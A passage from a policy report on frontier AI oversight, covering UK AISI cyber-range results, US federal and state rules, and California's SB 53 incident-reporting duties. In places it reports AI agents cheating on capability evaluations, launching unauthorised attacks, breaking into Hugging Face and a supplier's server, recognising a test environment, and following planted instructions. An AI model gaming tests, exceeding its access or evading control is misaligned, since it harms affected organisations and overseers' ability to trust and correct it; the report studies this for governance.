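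The institute then built harder tests. The most difficult, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with strong access controls, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated security software on its machines. The designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. The model starts on a connected computer without a login to the company's systems and has to recover a scrambled copy of an administrator's password from the research section. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had succeeded.

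| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts, and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

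Zorz lists the main reasons not to read this as proof that the models can break into any company. Nobody was defending the network, an important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. The most serious problem was a mistake in the router's settings, which let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. This made the test easier than its designers intended, but it does not explain why the older model failed every time, so the jump in ability between models looks real, although their absolute level of ability is uncertain.

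The institute's public figures on self-replication still describe models from summer 2025, because its blog announced no new round of RepliBench scores between December 2025 and late October 2026. This gap is odd because skill at breaking into networks would help an agent steal its own files and take over other machines, two of the steps where models used to struggle. The old scores are therefore probably much too low for current models, though cyber range tests can't measure by how much.

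All these tests measure what models can do when told to. The reassuring finding of December 2025 about what they do unprompted is out of date. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and in September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Models may also recognise that they are in a simulation. In one experiment an AI agent inside a closed test environment worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of its research.

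### What voluntary access is worth

Supporters of the British model can point to its speed. In the eight months after a model first completed The Last Ones, the institute built several harder ranges, and a model completed its hardest one. The EU needed nine months to draft its code of practice. A testing body with fixed legal procedures would probably have found it harder to replace its main tests so often, or to halve a published estimate within three months.

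They can also argue that developers are more likely to trust an institute without statutory powers. A developer takes a risk when it hands over a version of its model without safeguards, and it might hesitate if the same officials could use the results to fine it. If the law required it to cooperate, its lawyers might offer only the legal minimum. Skilled researchers may also prefer testing models to enforcing rules, which would help explain why they join the institute for less than industry pays. The institute's design has also been influential, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries.

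The weakness of this arrangement is that a developer can stop cooperating. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge the institute highly effective but warn that its reliance on companies' goodwill threatens its access to unreleased models. A refusal might also never become public. When the institute published its Zero Energy results, for instance, it had tested only OpenAI's models and said that it expected to test other companies' models in future. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the other companies had refused, had not yet been asked, or were waiting their turn.

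The institute tested Mythos Preview before release, but a stronger version arrived only after the institute had published its results. The first assessment understated what the model could do, even though the developer had cooperated throughout. A right to test before release would not solve this problem unless it also covered later versions.

Developers are also not required to wait for the institute before releasing a model. After a July 2026 test in which one of its agents acted against a real software project, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Developers could still release models in the meantime.

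The Zero Energy result had no legal force, but it prompted the NCSC to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The advice was sensible, but it left the work to potential victims, who may not have long to do it. In mid-2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

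Parliament's oversight is also weak. In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a request to meet.

Much of the argument for voluntary access is an objection to having the same body test models and punish developers. A law could give the institute a right to see new models for a fixed period and leave enforcement to another body. Developers would still have reasons to share more than the law required, because they benefit from the institute's expertise. How much they would share is uncertain, since no country has tried this arrangement with a testing body as capable as Britain's.

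### The bill that did not arrive

The Labour Party's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, said that ministers would seek to establish such rules, but it did not name a bill.

In March 2025 an MP asked whether the institute should get regulatory powers, including oversight of safety testing. The technology minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government still had a clear ambition to legislate on the most powerful systems. By July the emphasis had changed. When asked about statutory powers for the institute, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". Lloyd gave the House of Lords much the same answer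 in October, and a minister repeated it there in January 2026, in a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. By mid-2026 the government had not introduced a bill.

Regulation at the point of use has advantages. A medicines regulator knows far more about hospitals than an AI regulator would, and can judge a diagnostic tool by its effect on patients. But the approach depends on someone using the system for something a regulator already supervises. It does little to address internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because they fall outside every regulator's sector.

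## US federal policy in 2025: fewer federal rules and a campaign against state ones

At the start of 2025, President Donald Trump cancelled the main federal rule on frontier models, Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. The Federal Register published the order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as genomes. A developer had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training runs, who held the model's files, how it protected them, and what its safety tests had found. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the reports had to include the results of any tests of whether the model could replicate itself. Owners of very large computing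 clusters also had to report.

The order gave officials a right to be told about a model while it was still in training, almost two years before the EU's duties began. It did not require developers to get approval for anything.

Congress had passed no AI law that Biden could use. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, notes that he based the testing and reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers to secure the nation's defence. The government can use the act to demand information from companies about their industrial capacity, but opponents thought that applying it to commercial software stretched the law. Another part of section 4.2 covered foreigners who rent American cloud computing to train large models, and for this Biden relied on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks, as the U.S. House of Representatives'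 *House Document 118-75* records.

The rules rested on an executive order, so the next president could end them without Congress. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Little was lost at first, because probably no released model had yet crossed 10^26 operations, and the Commerce Department had never finished a rule it proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly. But models were about to cross that threshold, and the federal government no longer had a standing right to learn about them before release.

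### From safety institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within its standards agency, NIST, stayed open after the revocation. In August 2024 it had signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their models before release. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

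CAISI became the AI industry's main contact in the federal government. Its new mission was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It would also compare American and foreign models, look for back doors in foreign ones, and oppose what it considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

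The emphasis on demonstrable risks suited cyberattacks, which testers can stage and measure, better than loss of control, for which the evidence was still weak. Some of CAISI's work did concern agents. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure model it had tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would find them. This tested whether an outsider could hijack an agent, so it gives little idea of what an agent would do without interference.

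### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It recommended more than 90 federal actions, most of them meant to speed up the building and use of AI. The plan gave CAISI the lead in testing frontier models for national security risks, mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI would work with the models' developers, whose participation would remain voluntary. The plan also recommended that agencies recruit more AI researchers.

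Although the plan did not include loss of control among the risks to test for, it addressed part of the underlying problem. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to trust in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It therefore proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. The plan treated control as something the military needed before it could use AI. The research would still help with autonomy risk, but the proposal put no duty on companies whose agents were already running.

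Competition with China shaped much of the rest of the plan, which called for American dominance in AI and tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. It suggested building location checks into advanced chips so that officials could tell if one had reached a forbidden country. It also called for American companies to sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software, and directed CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda and censorship.

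### A Senate bill aimed at loss of control

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed much stricter rules in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have created a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The department has experience with secret and dangerous technology because it runs the national laboratories that maintain America's nuclear weapons.

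The bill covered systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over code, training data, model files and details of how they trained the system. The department would have run classified tests, including attacks by skilled testers, and arranged assessments by independent third parties. The bill would have banned anyone from deploying a covered system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying, and set a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

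The bill had an unusually broad definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", which included cases in which a system broke its operators' rules, worked beyond the scope they intended or undermined attempts to shut it down. The sales-report agent that broke into a supplier's server would have qualified, although its owners could have switched it off at any time. The bill also covered "scheming", in which a system deceives people about its abilities or aims.

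The developer would have had to take part in the tests, but could have deployed the system even if the department's report was alarming. The senators left the response to bad results to a plan for permanent federal oversight, which the department would have had to send Congress within about a year. The department would have had to consider nationalisation among its options for superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at most tasks and might escape their control).

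Supporters could argue that the government needed to see test results before it could write sensible standards. Developers had reason to worry about handing over their most valuable files, since a leak from the government would do as much damage as a theft from the company. The threshold is also outdated. By Kaplan's account, the bill would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026. Congress has not passed the bill.

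### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

Before that bill, Congress had fought over whether states could regulate AI at all. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into the budget bill that would have let states keep most of their AI laws but not enforce them. This is a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, although Congress would have put almost nothing in place of the state laws.

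The Senate had to change the proposal because the budget bill was moving under a procedure reserved for taxes and spending. Senator Ted Cruz, its main sponsor there, tied it to federal broadband money, so that a state would risk losing that money if it enforced its AI laws. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' control of their voices and likenesses. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision.

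On 1 July the Senate struck the preemption provision by 99 votes to 1. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* attributes the defeat to objections from both parties, and from Republican governors, over child safety and states' rights. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted to strike the provision once the compromise had collapsed. But supporters had failed to find a version that could pass, and later attempts to attach preemption to must-pass bills also failed.

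### The December 2025 order

Trump then tried to get much of the same result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, because only the Constitution, an act of Congress, a treaty or a regulation that Congress has authorised can override one. Trump therefore directed federal agencies to challenge state laws in court, withhold money from states, and look for existing federal powers that might override state rules.

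| Step | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished in spring 2026 |
| Loss of some broadband money for states on the list | Conditions due 11 March 2026 | Cannot apply to any state without the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | Draft in July 2026 |
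| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national reporting standard | 90 days after the list | Depends on the list |
| Proposal for a national law | None | Recommendations to Congress in March 2026 |

The task force could sue without the Commerce Department's list, but the order's broadband penalty and the FCC's deadline both depended on it. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* suggests that waiting for the list was one reason the task force had not sued anyone in its first weeks. The Commerce Department then missed its deadline, and according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), it had still not published the list when the first court case began.

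The order's most important provisions for autonomy risk concern disclosure. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to report information, since the amendment limits what the government can compel people to say. He also told the FCC to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones. Both provisions could affect laws like California's, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI from the proposal to Congress, but the task force can still challenge them.

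### What the order has produced

The Justice Department (2026) first acted against a state AI law on 24 April 2026, when it moved to join a lawsuit that Musk's xAI had filed against Colorado on 9 April. The suit challenged a 2024 law on AI used in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. The law required companies to prevent discrimination even when it was unintentional. For example, a hiring program that is not given applicants' race can still reject applicants of one race more often than those of another. The department argued that companies could prevent such differences only by taking race and sex into account, and that requiring them to do so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It also objected to the law's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity.

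No judge has ruled on that argument. Colorado agreed to a pause, and on 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) protected companies from penalties until two weeks after it rules on xAI's request to block the law. On 14 May the state replaced the law with a narrower one, which takes effect in January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law mostly requires companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them, explain an adverse result and, where practical, offer human review.

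This is the closest the campaign has come to a victory, but the lawsuit was probably not the main cause. Industry had attacked the law for two years, Colorado had already delayed it, and the court's order of 27 April allowed for the possibility that legislators would replace the law that session. The department did not confirm to Axios that the case was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

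The second case went worse for xAI. In July 2026 it sued Minnesota over a ban on tools that create realistic nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting the challenge (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). On 4 September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The judge did not decide whether the ban violated the First Amendment, and xAI appealed the same day (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

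Neither case involved a law on frontier models, and the Colorado argument would be of little use against one, because a duty to publish a safety framework does not require a company to consider anyone's race. The government would need a different argument, such as that the law compels speech or interferes with trade between states. The trade argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though it mostly affected farmers in other states.

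The FTC's draft statement challenges state laws on other grounds. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may be doing so if it steers a model's answers away from what users expect, even to comply with a state law. It cites Colorado's revised act as an example, but Stateline, a news service that covers state government, pointed out that legislators had already repealed the discrimination provision the FTC objected to. The commission also conceded that a company might avoid deception by disclosing what its model is designed to do. A company could then obey both the state and the FTC, which undermines the claim that state and federal law conflict.

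The order did not stop state legislators from proposing AI laws. Six months after Trump signed it, they had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, according to a Future of Privacy Forum count reported in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that they were writing narrower bills than before. That was partly because governors had vetoed or derailed broader ones as too hard on the industry. The threat of a federal lawsuit may also have made legislators more cautious, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of pressure within the states.

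### One national rule or fifty

Trump argues in his order that 50 sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and would slow American companies in a race with foreign adversaries. He also says some states regulate conduct beyond their borders and force "ideological bias" into models. He calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of the state rules.

The complaint about 50 sets of rules is reasonable for a small company whose hiring software must satisfy every state where its customers recruit. It is weaker for frontier models, because the main state laws on them apply to a few very large developers. The argument about China depends on how much a particular rule slows a company down. A developer could lose its lead during a long wait for a licence, but writing up tests it has already run should take little time.

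Critics responded to the administration most fully in their comments on the FTC's draft. The State Attorneys General (2026) wrote that the draft gave "the misimpression that state and federal laws cannot coexist to regulate AI". They argued that models are not neutral to begin with, so removing unlawful bias is "a Feature, not a Bug". EPIC (2026), a privacy group, wrote, "Complying with laws passed to protect consumers from AI harms is not deceptive". The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objected that the FTC "cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced". It also used the administration's free-speech argument against the draft, warning that a federal agency would become the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough.

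The critics have a stronger case on the law. Congress could replace the state rules with a national one, and several bills in 2026 proposed this, but the president cannot do it alone. On policy, the administration has a reasonable case for a single standard. But when it was attacking the state rules in December 2025, it had no federal standard to offer and had cancelled the reporting duty that might have become one.

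## US state laws on frontier developers, September 2025 to 2027

California passed the first US law written for developers of frontier models while the White House and its allies in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

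Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, in 2024, and had then asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Legislators weakened the new bill before it reached him. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't require audits. It also doesn't let the state attorney general adjust which developers it covers, a power described in the committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). According to a California Legislature analysis, the last amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

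### Who has duties under SB 53

SB 53 defines two classes of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a rich company can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

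Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and tell the state about risks from internal use of their models. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, so the attorney general could not fine a smaller frontier developer under SB 53 even if it broke the law by hiding an incident.

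### Catastrophic risk and evading control

Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. In that incident, the model must be doing one of these things:

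- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The last two are autonomy risks. "Evading the control" is broad, and the law does not require the loss of control to be permanent, so an agent that ignored its operator's stop command for an hour would fit. The harm requirement makes the definition narrow, since the agent would also have to threaten dozens of lives or a billion dollars' worth of property.

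The words "single incident" could be hard to apply to agents, which often run as many copies. If a thousand copies of one agent each did $2 million of damage at a different company, the total would be $2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or a thousand.

### What large developers publish and file

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model files. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively internally, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

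The law lets each company decide what its framework says. A developer has to explain its approach to using outside assessors, for example, but the law does not require it to hire any. The company must then comply with its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to enforce than a promise to test every model for self-replication before release, because a breach is harder to prove. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

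A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report. For a small developer, the report covers little more than the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the unredacted text for five years.

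SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not require a transparency report. Instead, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and reports to the office. They are confidential, although an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. Few other laws require companies to tell officials anything about a model before its release, but SB 53 gives officials no right to see the company's full assessment or test the model.

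### Incidents, penalties and whistleblowers

A frontier developer must report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

| What happened | Harm required before the developer must report |
|---|---|
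| Someone accessed, altered or removed a frontier model's files without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk came about | Harm resulting from it |
| The developer lost control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the episode must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

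The sales-report agent that broke into a supplier's server would fit none of these, because it hurt nobody, did little damage and did not deceive its developer. More serious events could also fall outside the law. If foreign spies stole a frontier model's files, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first heading until somebody was injured. The same would apply if a model copied itself to an outside server, unless it had deceived the developer to do so.

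Only the deception category can give officials a warning before anyone is harmed. It sensibly leaves out tests designed to provoke deception, since companies would otherwise have a reason to avoid running them. But the developer must recognise the deception and then decide whether it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company that values its reputation may worry more about being sued than about the fine.

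California's frontier AI law protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the public or a violation of that law. Large developers must offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and give those who use it monthly updates on the company's investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

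### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Because the large developers operate nationally, they will probably follow New York's deadline for any incident that both laws cover. A first report after three days will usually contain little about causes, but it gives officials a chance to warn others while an agent may still be active.

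Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as a first for a state law. California's legislators had planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement. Audits could also make California's SB 53 more effective. That law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, but the attorney general is unlikely to learn of a breach unless someone inside the company reports it. An auditor with access to the company's records could find one, although there may not be enough qualified auditors by 2028.

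As of late October 2026, only California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier models, according to a comparison in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A proposal in Massachusetts has not become law.

A federal law could still replace these state laws. SB 53 prepares for this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, even if that rule does not require reports to California. A developer that follows the federal rule then complies with California's. This partly addresses the complaint about 50 sets of rules, but no such federal rule existed when SB 53 passed.

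### The first year of SB 53

Outsiders know little about how many incidents companies have reported. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law and does not require the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised totals until 1 January 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due the same day. Secrecy can keep attackers from learning how to repeat an incident, but it also leaves the public unable to judge the reporting system for its first year.

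The best-known incidents of 2026 were not reported under SB 53. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. The state said that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered the law.

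That August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. Under its proposed definition, an incident would be serious if a model's behaviour could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The definition would no longer require deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so the sales-report agent might well qualify. But it might still exclude an agent that copied itself to a rented server, or one that deleted a company's files without exposing them.

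The stage of development may matter less than OpenAI's request suggests. A model whose training has already used more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model under SB 53, even if the company has not released it. The harm requirements are the larger obstacle, and extending the law to earlier stages would not help much unless those requirements also changed.

OpenAI also faced no penalty for failing to report the break-in, because the reporting duty did not apply. The attorney general could in principle still have asked whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, but answering that would require detailed evidence from inside the company. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that none of the three state laws specifies what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. In California, a report needs to include only the date, a short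 description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

SB 53 requires companies to keep, for five years, the unredacted text of documents they publish, which is unlikely to include an AI agent's logs. This is a serious gap because an investigator reconstructing a break-in would need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions and permissions it had, every command it issued and what the monitoring system flagged. A company might routinely delete some of those records within weeks.

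The law's effect on frameworks is harder to assess because, as the legislature found, the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. SB 53 added requirements that developers cover a common list of subjects, review their frameworks annually and comply with them. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face incident, and SB 53 requires it to publish and justify any material change.

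*Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends the law as a way to gather evidence when governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. On this view, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies check what the companies tell them. The American Enterprise Institute also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

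So far, California has relied much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. No one is required to audit developers' frameworks, and the state has no right to test their models. Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step, and say the state needs better capacity for evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. Some of the people involved in their study now have a stake in the law. One author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

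Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the stricter 2024 bill. Newsom has since moved some way toward stricter rules. On 18 November 2026, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### Frontier models below the 10^26 line

SB 53 also defines frontier models by a compute threshold, and by Kaplan's account most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, so they are not frontier models under the law. California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Anthropic's figure already includes those later stages, backslashN reported, so this counting rule does not change the result.

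Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer. Kaplan said "most", so its strongest models may still be above the threshold, as a commenter on backslashN's post noted, and training one such model is enough. But the main duties apply to each model separately, so Anthropic's framework need not cover a model below the threshold, and the company can release that model without a transparency report. If an agent built on it escaped control and killed someone, SB 53 would encourage but not require the company to report the incident.

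The whistleblower section is an exception, because it covers dangers from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes. An employee responsible for handling these risks could therefore warn the attorney general about a model the company has no duty to report on.

The counting rule can also treat similar models differently. The model in the earlier worked example used 6 × 10^25 operations. If reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 8 × 10^25 and SB 53 does not cover the model. A second round that adds 3 × 10^25 brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the updated model is covered. If the developer then uses that model to teach a new, smaller one, whose own training takes 2 × 10^25 operations, the count apparently starts again, because the new model is not a modification of the old one. SB 53 would then not cover the smaller model, even if it inherits much of the larger one's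 ability.

All of these versions would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Kaplan's figure is only an upper limit, and Anthropic says many Claude models used considerably less, so the figure doesn't show that every Claude model is above the threshold. A model below the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of California's, would escape the EU's presumption, but the Commission could still designate it on other grounds. California dropped its closest equivalent to this power, which would have let the attorney general adjust who the law covers.

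A lower threshold would cover more companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations because it could burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks said leading models use about 10^27 operations. That may be right for the largest models, but it isn't true of all leading models if some that advanced the frontier used a tenth of that or less.

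The objection is weaker in California, where the heaviest duties already depend on revenue. If the state lowered its threshold to 10^25, firms below the $500 million revenue test would face only the basic transparency report, incident reporting and whistleblower rules. This looks like the simplest fix, although it would also cover large companies' older and less capable models.

The change would need new legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but it cannot change the definitions itself. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour compute over measures of capability, because developers know a model's capability only after training.

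One such measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use it when setting limits on their own progress. It would show when a model had become more capable without more computing. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, when models learn skills such as writing code. A threshold based on loss alone could miss much of what makes a language model a capable agent.

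The EU code's drafters expected the opposite problem, that the 10^25 threshold would cover too many companies. Both problems can occur at once, because as training becomes more efficient, a frontier model may use less compute than before, while more firms can afford the same amount. No single compute threshold can then cover every frontier developer and exclude all others.

### One set of documents for California and Brussels

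A company that operates in both California and the EU can reuse much of its paperwork. California's law and the EU's code of practice both call for a safety framework with capability thresholds, safeguards, security measures and plans for incidents. Both also call for a report on each new model, and California lets developers include the required information in a longer document, such as the "system card" that many already publish. A framework that satisfied the EU's code would need few additions for California, but one written only for California could lack the safety margins, forecasts and measurable tiers that the code requires.

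| | State laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public, with redactions | Unredacted copy to the AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Public summary of risk assessments | Detailed evidence for the AI Office |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries to California, normally every three months | Part of the framework and model report |
| First incident report | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
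| Outside checks | California requires disclosure of evaluators' role; Illinois requires annual audits from 2028 | Outside evaluators must test the model, with exceptions |

The largest practical difference concerns incidents without injuries. The code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if nobody is hurt. The code also requires a final report on the causes, which fills part of the gap that LaRoche found in the state laws.

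SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU code's promise to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, so a company can release a dangerous model if its framework allows it and it describes the risks honestly. But if the company releases a model that its framework rules out, California can penalise it directly for violating the framework, whereas the Commission would first have to establish a breach of the AI Act.

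## The White House asks to see models before release, June to August 2026

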